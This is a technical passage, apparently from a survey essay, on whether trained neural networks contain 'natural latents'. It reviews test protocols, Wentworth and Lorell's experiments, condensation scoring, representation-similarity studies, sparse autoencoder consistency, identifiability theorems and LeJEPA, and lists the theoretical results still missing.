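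At least three controls are necessary. The first is to pair each latent with the continuation of a different text, where the classifier should do no better than guessing from the latent's overall frequencies. The second is to insert the same random four-digit code at a fixed place in both passages. This adds 13.3 bits of shared information, and the estimates should rise by that amount if the latent includes the code. The third is to repeat the search on the activations of an untrained network that reads the same texts. Finding an equally good latent there would show that the texts have a natural latent, but not that training led the network to represent it.

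The researcher also has to set the standard for success in advance. For example, she could require that X₂ leave less than a tenth of the latent's entropy uncertain, and that the second model close at least nine tenths of the gap between the third model and the original. Missing these targets may only mean that the predictors were poorly trained, so it doesn't establish a negative result by itself. A latent has clearly failed if the alternative endings put the redundancy error above the limit. It has also failed as an exact mediator if, among texts with the same latent value, some feature of X₁ predicts a feature of X₂ more strongly than it does after she shuffles the continuations among those texts. If the controls worked, larger predictors stopped improving the bounds, and every layer and latent size she tried still missed the targets, she would have strong evidence against a small natural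 latent between consecutive passages in that network.

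## What experiments on networks have come closest to a test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of mediation and redundancy in a trained network. Most of the theory first appeared on LessWrong, and in February 2026 no title in the forum's *Natural Abstraction* index mentioned such a test. The *Natural Abstractions* page of an online survey of alignment research lists none either, and four searches of preprints and the wider web found nothing. A search this small could easily have missed something. But the survey estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject, so it would not be surprising if none of them had tried.

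### Wentworth and Lorell's attempts

Wentworth planned experiments from the start. His September 2021 progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes three kinds. He would simulate a physical system in detail and check whether the information relevant to distant parts of the system has few dimensions. He would check whether that information matches concepts people use. Finally, he would train a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the trained model. This third kind would have come closest to a test on a network.

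After six months Wentworth could not run any of them, because he had no efficient way to calculate what one part of a simulation reveals about a distant part. Even writing out the answer as a full table of probabilities is impractical. If a piece of a chair consists of 100 small patches of wood, each with ten possible states, the table has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems and hoped to extend it by treating other systems as approximately linear over small regions. This plan failed for chaotic systems because the information they erase depends on the large-scale paths they follow, which an approximation confined to a small region leaves out.

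Wentworth mentioned two experiments in his 2022 update that he had run but not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and "basically did not" succeed. He also tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions, in a sense he didn't specify, in a network that generates images, and this worked "quite well". Both experiments came before natural latents were defined, so neither tested the conditions in that definition.

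Wentworth and Lorell's unsuccessful image editor was a more serious attempt. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image generator, hoping the edits would match human concepts better than those of existing tools. At every step they used the easiest and crudest method available. They spent three or four months on the project and came to regard it as a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. Wentworth later said the results were about as good as those of his earlier experiment, which had used a small network for handwritten digits. He had raised his standard from moving anything in a natural way to moving one person's head.

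A working editor would still have been only indirect evidence, because it could succeed without redundancy or mediation holding. Moving a head by changing some activations shows only that those activations affect the picture. Redundancy would require that the head's position can be inferred from each of several separate parts of the picture, such as the person's neck and shadow. Mediation would require that those parts share no further information once the activations are known.

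In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth writes that he would still like someone to train networks on images or video of physical systems, work out how each network represents those systems, and look for similarities across architectures and datasets. He reports no results from such an experiment, and by then his main focus had moved on from natural latents.

### A score from a related theory

The closest published measurements concern condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat (2025). *Elementary Condensation*, an online post, applies the theory's scoring rule to features from small language models. The rule assumes that information about a text is stored in items. Each item has a scope, the set of words it is about, and the items covering a word must be enough to reconstruct it. Answering a question about some of the words requires reading every item whose scope includes any of them.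 The score is the number of bits read beyond the entropy of those words.

The post's first example has three words. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then chosen independently, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals and from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The best filing system stores the topic once for all three words, plus one bit for each word. A question about one word then takes 2 bits to answer, which is the entropy of one word, and a question about all three takes 4, which is their joint entropy.

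When a single item covers all the words, as here, a perfect score requires both natural latent conditions. If a question about one word requires no more information than that word's entropy, the shared item can't contain anything the word doesn't reveal, so the shared item is redundant. If a question about all the words requires no more information than their joint entropy, the separate items can't have anything in common beyond the shared item, so the shared item mediates between the words. The topic is therefore an exact natural latent over the three words.

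A tiny transformer trained on this data represents the topic, since a weighted sum of its activations gives the topic with perfect accuracy. This is weak evidence for the theorem's prediction, because each word on its own reveals the topic. Almost any four distinct lists of activations, one for each word, would allow the same result, so an untrained network would probably produce it too.

The main experiments compare three ways of extracting features from activations. One is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active for any input. Another is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The third uses random directions as a control. The post turns each feature into a yes-or-no variable, assigns it to the word positions with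 which it shares information, and calculates the score over 50,000 short texts.

1. In artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 percent of the best possible saving. Each concept was present 15 percent of the time, and the score was best when each feature was set to be active at that same rate.
2. On the first eight words of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again did best and random directions did worst, both in a small transformer and in GPT-2 small. The gaps were smaller.
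3. In a test where GPT-2 small had to notice that the sixth word repeated the first, principal components won easily.

The third result comes from differences in how many words activate each feature. The first word came from a list of 50, so the shared information was 5.6 bits. The sparse autoencoder's best features each picked out one word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four such features provide only 0.56 bits, because 46 of the 50 words activate none of them. Each principal component was active for about a fifth of the list, so four of them can provide up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the extraction method suits the kind of variable, and a poor score is limited evidence about the network itself.

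The scoring also requires much less sharing than redundancy does. A word position counts as part of a feature's scope if it shares some information with the feature. The sparse autoencoder's best feature on the stories responded to "once upon a time there was a". The word "upon" in second place is almost enough to identify this phrase, but "a" in seventh place is not. A test for natural latents would need two groups of words that each nearly determine the feature, and a separate measurement of how much information the groups still share once the feature is known.

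On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately, so none gave a useful saving. The post attributes this to the choice of variables, since the fifth word of one random passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. The post also does not test the theorem that matters most for comparing models, that any two sufficiently good filing systems must contain nearly the same information at each scope. It suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and checking whether they agree in this sense.

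### Redundancy among a layer's units

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how useful a layer remains when only a random subset of its units is kept. In one experiment they used the 2,048 units in the last layer before the output of ResNet-50, an image network. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses weighted sums of activations, to sort small pictures into ten categories. A probe using a random 20 percent of the units, about 410, came within 5 percent of the accuracy of a probe using all of them.

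This is good evidence for redundancy, with groups of units as the observables and the picture's category as the latent. Since a fifth of the layer is enough, one can choose two groups that don't overlap, as the theorem requires. Suppose a probe on either group is right 90 percent of the time. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the category is at most

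h(0.1) + 0.1 log₂ 9 ≈ 0.79 bits

out of 3.32. A probe that reported well-calibrated probabilities could give a tighter bound.

The category probably doesn't mediate between two groups of 410 units, because the groups probably also share information about the background, the lighting and the object's position, none of which the category accounts for. However, the result suggests that a better latent might be a small set of quantities underlying the activations. If the activations depend mainly on 50 such quantities, almost any 410 units provide more than enough readings to recover them, which would explain why random subsets work so well. If the rest of each unit's activity is independent noise, those 50 quantities also mediate between the groups.

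For two equal groups with low noise, the redundancy error would then be about 25 bits, because the floor for each of the 50 continuous quantities is half a bit. If the rest of the activity is not independent across groups, mediation fails. Neither probe accuracy nor the study's other measure, the similarity between a subset and the whole layer, can distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to remove the 50 quantities and check what the two groups still share.

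Nanda and colleagues also found that the degree of redundancy depended largely on the network's training objective and data, and that the number of units needed depended on the task. Redundancy in one network for one set of categories is therefore a poor guide to how well the condition would hold for other networks or categories.

### Separating shared information from private information

In the layer experiment, nobody knew in advance what the groups of units shared. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* by using pairs of images generated from known factors. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a short random code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Their version divides the code for each image into a common part and a private part, and trains the common parts of the two codes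 to match. It recovered the shared factors and accurately estimated how much information they contained.

The matching requirement is a form of redundancy over the two images. Whether mediation also holds depends on how one builds the pairs. Suppose the two images in each pair share one of three shapes and one of six sizes, while everything else varies independently. Either image is enough to determine the shape and size, and the images are independent given shape and size, so these factors are an exact natural latent of log₂ 18, or 4.17, bits. Success on such pairs shows that a network can find a natural latent from high-dimensional samples when one exists.

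That answers part of the critics' objection, because the observables are images rather than a few coin tosses. But the network was trained to find shared information, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary classifier or language model represents such latents. Ordinary photographs also may not share any information exactly, so a test on them would have to allow small mismatches in the common code and then measure the dependence that the code doesn't explain.

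*Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) applies a related idea to pairs of vision tasks. Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner's original scheme, from 1974, sends one shared message to two receivers and a private message to each. If Λ is the shared message, a function of the two observables, and every message uses an ideal code, then

bits sent = H(X₁, X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

bits received = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

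The total received counts the shared message twice, since both receivers get it. The equations follow from adding up the lengths of the messages. The number of unnecessary bits sent equals the mediation error, and the number of unnecessary bits received equals the sum of the two redundancy errors. If both numbers are zero, the shared message is a natural latent.

The 2026 work trains neural networks to produce the three messages from an image, with each receiver doing a different task. The system keeps only the information the tasks need at a chosen level of accuracy. In two-task comparisons on six vision benchmarks, it consistently did better than coding for each task separately. This shows that the tasks share information and that training can put some of it in a common channel.

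Here the observables are what two tasks require from the same image, so a common channel might contain the outlines of objects. To test for a natural latent, a researcher would have to compare the bits sent and received with the true entropies on the right-hand side of the equations. A compression system gives only upper bounds on those entropies, so outperforming separate codes doesn't show that either kind of waste is near zero. The researcher would also need to check that an ordinary network trained for one of the tasks contains the common message, because otherwise the experiment would not be about what networks learn by themselves.

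### Similarity scores between networks

People more often support claims of convergence by comparing different networks' representations of the same inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their measures is the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that two networks' representations have in common. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks tended to have more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per network, that would mean an average of 1.6 in common.

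Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, contrast the Platonic claim with work on "Rosetta neurons", single units in different models that respond to the same pattern. The Platonic claim is that the relations between inputs become alike across networks, and it doesn't require individual units to match. Rosetta neurons are closer to a translation, because each pair gives a specific variable that one can read from both networks.

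Neither kind of comparison tests mediation or redundancy, since neither divides the input into parts. Two copies of the same network have a similarity of 1 even if their activations consist entirely of irrelevant details. A score can also be low when one representation can be translated perfectly into the other. Centred kernel alignment, another common measure, compares the similarities between inputs in one representation with those in another. Suppose Alice's representation is one number, and Bob's contains the same number along with 99 independent numbers of equal variance. Bob's determines Alice's exactly, but linear centred kernel alignment gives a score of only 0.1.

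The evidence for convergence has also weakened since 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity simply because of their size. When it corrected for this, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. A natural latent might produce such agreement, but so could many other shared features of the data.

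The cause of any remaining convergence is also disputed. *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* (2026) argues that networks converge on the statistics of a human-scale world, recorded by human instruments and selected by people. A reader replied with results from networks trained on which things occur close together in time. Shuffling the order removed 95 percent of the signal, which the reader took as evidence that the networks had learned real temporal structure. The reader also reported that concepts carried over to unseen novels only when the training text was too large to memorise. The reader gave these results in a comment, without enough detail to check them.

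Whether the shared data came from people hardly matters for the theorems. They assume agreement on observables, so they cover two networks that agree because they learned from similar data. The argument that networks agree because they share human data counts against the wider hypothesis that very different minds would arrive at the same concepts. A test of the theorems would still need to show that some variable is natural over parts of those data and then find it in both networks.

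### Features that recur across random seeds

Sparse autoencoders allow a more specific comparison, because researchers can match their features one by one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same activations and changed only the random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features recurred across seeds. An older design that penalises total activation was more consistent than a newer one that allows a fixed number of active features.

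Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that much of this inconsistency is avoidable. With suitable design choices, features matched across seeds had an average similarity of 0.80 for SAEs trained on language model activations. This suggests that the earlier figure of 30 percent reflects the method as well as the network, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of features recur. The network was also the same in every run, so a feature's failure to recur can't show that two networks have different concepts.

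Autoencoders can also capture the same information even when few of their features recur. One could represent a choice among 50 words with 50 features, one for each word, while another used six features as binary digits. No feature would match, though each set would determine the other. Natural latents are unique only up to this kind of relabelling, so a fair comparison would have to measure how well one whole set of features predicts the other. Conversely, a feature could recur in every run because it is prominent in the activations at a single word, even if no other part of the text reveals it.

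A researcher could test whether recurrence is connected to natural latents by splitting texts into two separate passages and comparing the features that recur with those that don't. If recurrence reflects naturalness, she should be able to infer the recurring features more reliably than the others from either passage alone, and the recurring features should explain most of what the passages share. She would have to match the two groups by how often their features are active, because rare features have little entropy and would otherwise seem easy to predict.

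## Results that would connect the theory to networks

Even a successful test would cover only one network and one choice of observables. To predict what other networks contain, researchers need general results, and at least five are missing. Each could be proved or refuted, and even a fairly weak version of each would be useful. Parts of some of them follow from the theory's existing theorems.

### Training that produces natural latents

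One missing result would show that training, under stated conditions, gives a network internal variables that mediate between named observables. To be useful, it would also have to show that training discards most of what the observables don't share, because a copy of X₁ mediates too.

Wentworth and Lorell expect this from systems that must predict through a narrow channel, and a short calculation makes their intuition precise. Suppose a network reads X₁, keeps a rounded state S, and predicts X₂ from S alone. Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ have a natural latent Λ and that S has at most s bits more entropy than Λ.

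1. If the network's average loss on X₂ is within δ bits of the best possible loss given X₁, then S mediates with an error of at most δ.
2. By the central theorem, H(Λ | S) ≤ δ + 2ε_red.
3. S therefore contains at most s + δ + 2ε_red bits that Λ does not.
4. X₂ reveals Λ to within ε_red, so H(S | X₂) ≤ s + δ + 3ε_red.

If a state predicts well through a narrow enough channel, it is therefore itself an approximate natural latent. In the bag of dice with five rolls per batch, a state with 0.05 spare bits and a loss within 0.01 bits of the best possible would have a redundancy error of at most 0.063 bits.

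Nobody has shown that training keeps s small. The usual training objective doesn't penalise spare information, and a large layer can hold tens of thousands of bits of it. A useful result would prove, even for one family of artificial texts, that some common ingredient of training, such as random noise in the activations, limits the spare information to a few bits. Interpretability researchers would then know which layers were worth searching before running a test.

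### Translation between models that disagree

The tiny-mixtures counterexample rules out a general guarantee for models whose predictions differ slightly in KL divergence, but it does not rule out a guarantee that depends only on the relevant differences. When Bob's latent B mediates exactly in his model, the existing bound adds the whole divergence D(P ‖ Q), which is about 100 bits on a 1,000-byte text for two Pythia training runs. Some of this may be disagreement about X₁ alone or X₂ alone, which is not relevant.

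To see why, take Bob's distribution Q, multiply the probability of each pair (x₁, x₂) by a factor u(x₁) and a factor v(x₂), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result Q′. Bob's rule for computing B from the data stays the same, and B still mediates exactly, because neither factor involves both observables. Factorization transfer therefore applies to Q′ as well as to Q, so

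H(A | B) ≤ D(P ‖ Q′) + 2ε_red

for whichever factors make the divergence smallest. When Alice and Bob agreed about the dice but disagreed about 1,000 unrelated coin tosses, their models diverged by 68 bits. The right factors reduce this to zero. For the channel that may be broken, no factors help, because Alice and Bob already agree about each string by itself.

We lack evidence about how much divergence remains for real networks. Even showing that it stays below 0.1 bits between successive versions of one language model, on one named class of texts, would be useful. A company that had found a latent in one version could then rely on the next version's mediators to contain it.

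### One concept in a large network

The bounds should also not grow with the size of the network. Chunking removes the number of observables from the formula, but two large chunks can still share many bits that the latent leaves unexplained. For a single concept R, a researcher can apply the central theorem to smaller observables, namely a feature F₁ of X₁ and a feature F₂ of X₂ that each reveal R:

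H(R | M) ≤ I(F₁; F₂ | M) + H(R | F₁) + H(R | F₂)

In the earlier example, 512 independent pairs of variables left 5.12 bits of dependence between the chunks. If the two features use only ten of those pairs, the dependence between them is at most 0.1 bits, which is small enough for a one-bit concept.

This inequality is a theorem, but it is not yet known whether the leftover dependence in a real network is spread thinly in this way or concentrated in the features that reveal the concept. A proof that it is spread thinly would be useful even if it covered only concepts with a few possible values. An auditor interested only in honesty, for example, could then ignore the mediator's failures on everything else.

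### Translations that someone can compute

Low conditional entropy doesn't help if we can't compute the translation. When a language model writes its own text, we can always compute it if a practical classifier can read the latent from the continuation X₂. Suppose a classifier reads the topic from X₂ with a 1 percent error rate. We can run the network from its state S to write a fresh continuation and apply the classifier to that. Because S mediates exactly, the fresh continuation has the same relation to X₁ as the original, so the error rate is still 1 percent. The encrypted message from the earlier example is consistent with this, because no practical classifier can read it from either observable.

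Writing 500 tokens for every reading would be too slow for a monitor that checks a model at each word, so its designers need a function that works directly on the activations. A limited theorem would be enough for this. It would need to show that if a small classifier can read a latent from either observable, then some weighted sum of the mediator's activations also reveals it, and that a few thousand labelled examples are enough to find the weights.

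Finally, researchers need to check the conditions with a feasible number of samples. The weak point in the test protocol for a 16-bit latent is very rare texts on which two models' log-probabilities differ enormously. Without an assumption about such texts, the margin of error for a million samples was about 16 bits. A proof that these texts contribute less than 0.1 bits, for language models whose token probabilities stay within stated limits, would let an outside reviewer accept or reject a claimed latent without trusting the people who found it.

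### Why data alone don't fix the latents

Identifiability theory already has theorems that connect training to latent variables. It studies when data and assumptions determine a model's latents up to a stated class of transformations, such as rotations or relabelling.

Some assumptions are unavoidable because models with different latents can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a model explains people's heights and weights with two latents: a person's percentile in height, and their percentile in weight among people of that height. Another model uses the person's percentile in weight, and their percentile in height among people of that weight. In each model, the two latents are independent and uniformly distributed, and both models reproduce the data exactly. However, "heavy for one's height" is a latent only in the first model. No amount of data about heights and weights can distinguish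 the two models, and the same construction works for any continuous data.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) sorts the ways around this into two groups. Some researchers add information about the latents, such as the order of events in time, several views of the same object, or interventions. Others restrict the function that turns latents into data. The paper proves that if each factor in an image controls its own set of pixels, with no overlap, and can't be split further, then any learned model with the same property recovers the factors. This holds even if the factors are statistically dependent. A weaker version of the result covers overlapping sets of pixels, provided that neither set contains the other, which allows for some shadows and reflections.

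Restrictions like these are hard to reconcile with redundancy. The lighting and the camera both affect nearly every pixel, so each is easy to infer from either half of a photograph, but the sets of pixels they affect overlap almost completely. Natural latents avoid the problem of the heights and weights in a different way. The theory guarantees only that every mediator contains the redundant information, whatever else the mediator contains and however it is arranged. It doesn't try to recover the latents of a true model.

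### What LeJEPA recovers

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder (a network that turns an input into a list of numbers) to give similar outputs for related views, such as neighbouring frames of a video. An encoder could meet this goal perfectly by giving the same output for every input, but that output would carry no information about the input. LeJEPA, a version from 2025, prevents this by pushing the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with independent components of equal variance.

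In May 2026 Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions this training recovers the latents behind the data. They assume n independent Gaussian latents, z, and an unknown nonlinear function that turns them into observations. The second view comes from

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the views. Let h(z) be the encoder's output as a function of the latents. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) Gaussian. The lowest possible value is 2(1 − ρ)n, and the encoder reaches it only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

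The proof splits each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ across the two views, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³, so any nonlinearity lowers the correlation between the two views' outputs. With ρ = 0.9, a linear output contributes 0.2 to the loss. An output with 10 percent of its variance quadratic and the rest linear has correlation 0.891 and contributes 0.218.

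They also prove a converse. If the latents are independent, keep the same distribution between views, and change by adding noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. With another distribution, the most slowly changing feature of a latent still consistently rises or consistently falls as the latent increases, but along a curve. This curve would not matter in the theory of natural latents, because transforming a variable in this way doesn't change the information it contains.

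For approximate training, the expected squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is the excess of the loss over its minimum, and ε is the distance of the outputs' covariance from the target. In the example, δ is 0.018 and D is 0.1, exactly the quadratic share of the variance. But the bound weakens in high dimensions. If 1 percent of every output's variance is quadratic and the covariance matches the target exactly, the bound per latent is 0.011 for ten latents and 0.11 for 1,024. For 100,000 latents it is 10, which is vacuous, since outputs unrelated to the latents would have an error of only 2.

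In simulations with 1,024 latents, a linear readout from the encoder's outputs explained 99.96 percent of the latents' variance, compared with 76 percent for a readout from the raw data. The encoder had the same kind of architecture as the network that scrambled the latents, so this mainly tests whether training finds the optimum. A harder test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The linear fit (R²) reached 0.95 when Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, but the overall fit never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from an arm pursuing goals.

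The goal-directed movements broke several assumptions, including the assumption that both joints have the same ρ. Breaking that assumption can make an encoder drop a latent. If one latent has a correlation of 0.99 between views and another has 0.9, the square of the first has a correlation of 0.98. An encoder that only had to keep the right covariance would output that square in place of the second latent. In the goal-directed data, the second joint changed faster than the first, and a linear readout recovered almost nothing about the second joint when the views were only one or two frames apart.

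The latents in this theorem are not good natural latents. If the two views are X₁ and X₂, with ρ = 0.9, 1,024 latents, and observations that lose no information, the views share about 1,227 bits. The trade-off formula for Gaussian pairs then implies that an exact mediator has an average redundancy error of at least 474 bits per view. LeJEPA still recovers the latents almost perfectly, so a network can learn to represent continuous quantities that fail the natural latent conditions. A failed test for natural latents therefore wouldn't show that a network had learned nothing about the world.

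However, the LeJEPA theorem needs assumptions that natural latents don't. It requires a particular training objective, latents with a known distribution, and exactly as many outputs as latents. Natural latents can be discrete or continuous and of any size, and the second model can be any model that makes the same predictions as the first. The LeJEPA theorem compares the encoder with the world directly, so it doesn't require two models to make the same predictions.

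### More concepts than units

Most networks have far more latents to represent than units in a layer, so matching the number of outputs to the number of latents is unrealistic. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) proposes that training makes the activations a linear function of the latents, and that sparse coding, which reconstructs the activations from as few features as possible, then separates the latents again.

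For the first step, they rely on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues about classifiers. If the data fit the theorem's model and an encoder with a linear classifier on top reaches the lowest possible loss, the encoder must represent the latents linearly. As an illustration, they compare a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the first two add up to roughly those for the third, which is not true of the pixels.

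The second step uses compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of values, most of them zero, from a few measurements. If at most K of N latents are active at once, the number of units M has to exceed K log(N/K), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, a million latents with 100 active require about 920 units, which fits within a layer of 4,096. With 1,000 active, they require about 6,900, more than the layer has.

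The two steps can't yet be combined, because the classifier theorem assumes that M equals N, whereas the second step is needed because M is smaller than N. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also point out that finding the sparsest combination is computationally hard in general and that ordinary sparse autoencoders can't do it optimally, which may partly explain why the autoencoders' features differ between training runs. Even a perfect linear code would leave out some information. If activations simply added up, a blue triangle with a red square would produce the same activations as a red triangle with a blue square.

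For language models, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) has a result closer to what a translator needs. In its model, hidden concepts generate both the text so far and the next token. If the next tokens depend on the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, the learned representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text. When the text nearly determines a concept, one of these log-probabilities is far above the others. If the linear function preserved that difference, a weighted sum of activations would reveal the concept. The theory of natural latents can't guarantee such a simple translation. The paper's result depends on its assumed model of how concepts generate text.

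### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Identifiability theorems have a problem similar to the tiny-mixtures problem. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that some of them fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions. One theorem assumes that the latents are Gaussian and that the function from latents to data is piecewise linear. Under these assumptions, the data determine the latents up to a linear transformation. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including functions that scramble the latents.

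Buchholz and Schölkopf's example uses two Gaussian latents and a function that rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This twists the plane into a spiral but leaves the distribution of points unchanged. A piecewise linear approximation to the twist is identifiable in theory, but the data are almost indistinguishable from data with no twist. When they trained a variational autoencoder on such data, starting from the correct answer, it still drifted to a simple rotation of the data, because the small advantage of the correct answer couldn't outweigh the method's bias toward simple functions.

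Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove a positive result for functions that nearly preserve small distances. If the true latents are independent and not Gaussian, one can recover latents whose average correlation with them is at least 1 − CΘ², where Θ measures how far the function is from preserving small distances and C is a constant. Halving Θ cuts the guaranteed maximum shortfall from perfect correlation to a quarter. A similar theorem for differences in predictions would help the theory of natural latents. Buchholz and Schölkopf's method suggests looking for a measure of error under which small violations are harmless, instead of insisting on the most general measure.

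No single theorem covers all these cases. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing guarantees for conditional latent variable models as largely specific to each model, and proposes a unified framework. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is far more general than most of these guarantees, but it doesn't involve training.

### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to match many latents at once. Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, compares the stored items to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. With an efficient set of notebooks, a clerk can answer any group of questions by fetching as little text as possible. Information that matters to only one question has its own notebook, whereas a natural latent leaves that information out.

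The main theorem is about two systems of notebooks for the same questions. If both systems are perfectly efficient, then for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions together contain the same information in both systems. Suppose four photographs show one street, and two of them show the same house. Both systems must contain the same information about the street, and about the street and house combined, but they may differ on the house alone. One could record that the house is brick, and the other that it is built of the street's usual material. Anyone who knows the street can convert one record into the other.

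Few real datasets allow perfect efficiency, so Eisenstat also has an approximate theorem. His 2026 post, *Research directions in condensation*, discusses conditions under which its bounds are good. In one example, the latents are the unknown biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, but each die contributes to many sums, so its bias can be recovered from a large enough collection. This relaxes the redundancy requirement, because a concept has to be recoverable from enough observations together rather than from each one alone.

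How much the theorem guarantees depends on how well separated the latents are. If their sets of observations differ enough, latents in the two systems match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one system determines each latent in the other. In Eisenstat's example of a visual scene with a tree and its branches, the shape of the tree should be recoverable without measuring any one branch, which is reasonable if the tree is much larger than the branch. When there are objects of every size in between, the strict conditions fail, and it is unclear how much agreement remains.

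Condensation is even further from networks than natural latents are. Eisenstat asks for examples that are "a bit less artificial" than the dice. *Elementary Condensation* points out that the theory has no algorithm for finding a good set of notebooks, and that the number of possible sets of tags doubles with every token, from 255 for eight tokens to about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Neither source has a theorem showing that training leads a network towards an efficient organisation, but such a theorem would cover a whole hierarchy of concepts, whereas a natural latent puts everything that two observables share into one variable.

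### Experiments first or theory first

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps to work on, and partly about whether to run more experiments first. Wentworth wants to finish the theory first and doubts that results about current language models would transfer. His unsuccessful image editor gives his view some support, since it took months and he learned little from it. Experiments would also miss some errors, such as those that depend on the very rare event separating Alice's latent from Bob's.

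Experiments can keep theorists from spending years on assumptions that networks don't satisfy. LeJEPA, for example, worked in practice before anyone could say what it recovered. The theorem then identified Gaussian latents as the crucial condition, and the robot arm experiment showed how badly recovery can fail when the data come from purposeful behaviour. Researchers could use each result to decide what to do next. *Elementary Condensation* is a smaller example. Its author published a rough scoring method before testing the theorem behind it, on the grounds that independent attempts by more people would be more useful than private polishing.

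Buchholz and Schölkopf's work suggests a theoretical explanation for the autoencoder's drift away from the correct answer, which an experimenter might otherwise blame on the training. Their analysis shows that the data contained almost no signal to learn from, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

Whether proofs or experiments should come first probably depends on which result is missing. Showing that a bound holds for every pair of models requires a proof, but the amount of spare information a trained network keeps has to be measured, because a proof about an idealised network can't establish it. For a language model, this means estimating how well a continuation determines the model's rounded state, which existing methods can at least bound. If the model kept only a few spare bits, the argument about narrow channels would already apply to it. If it kept thousands, theorists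 would have to explain a small function of the state rather than the state itself.
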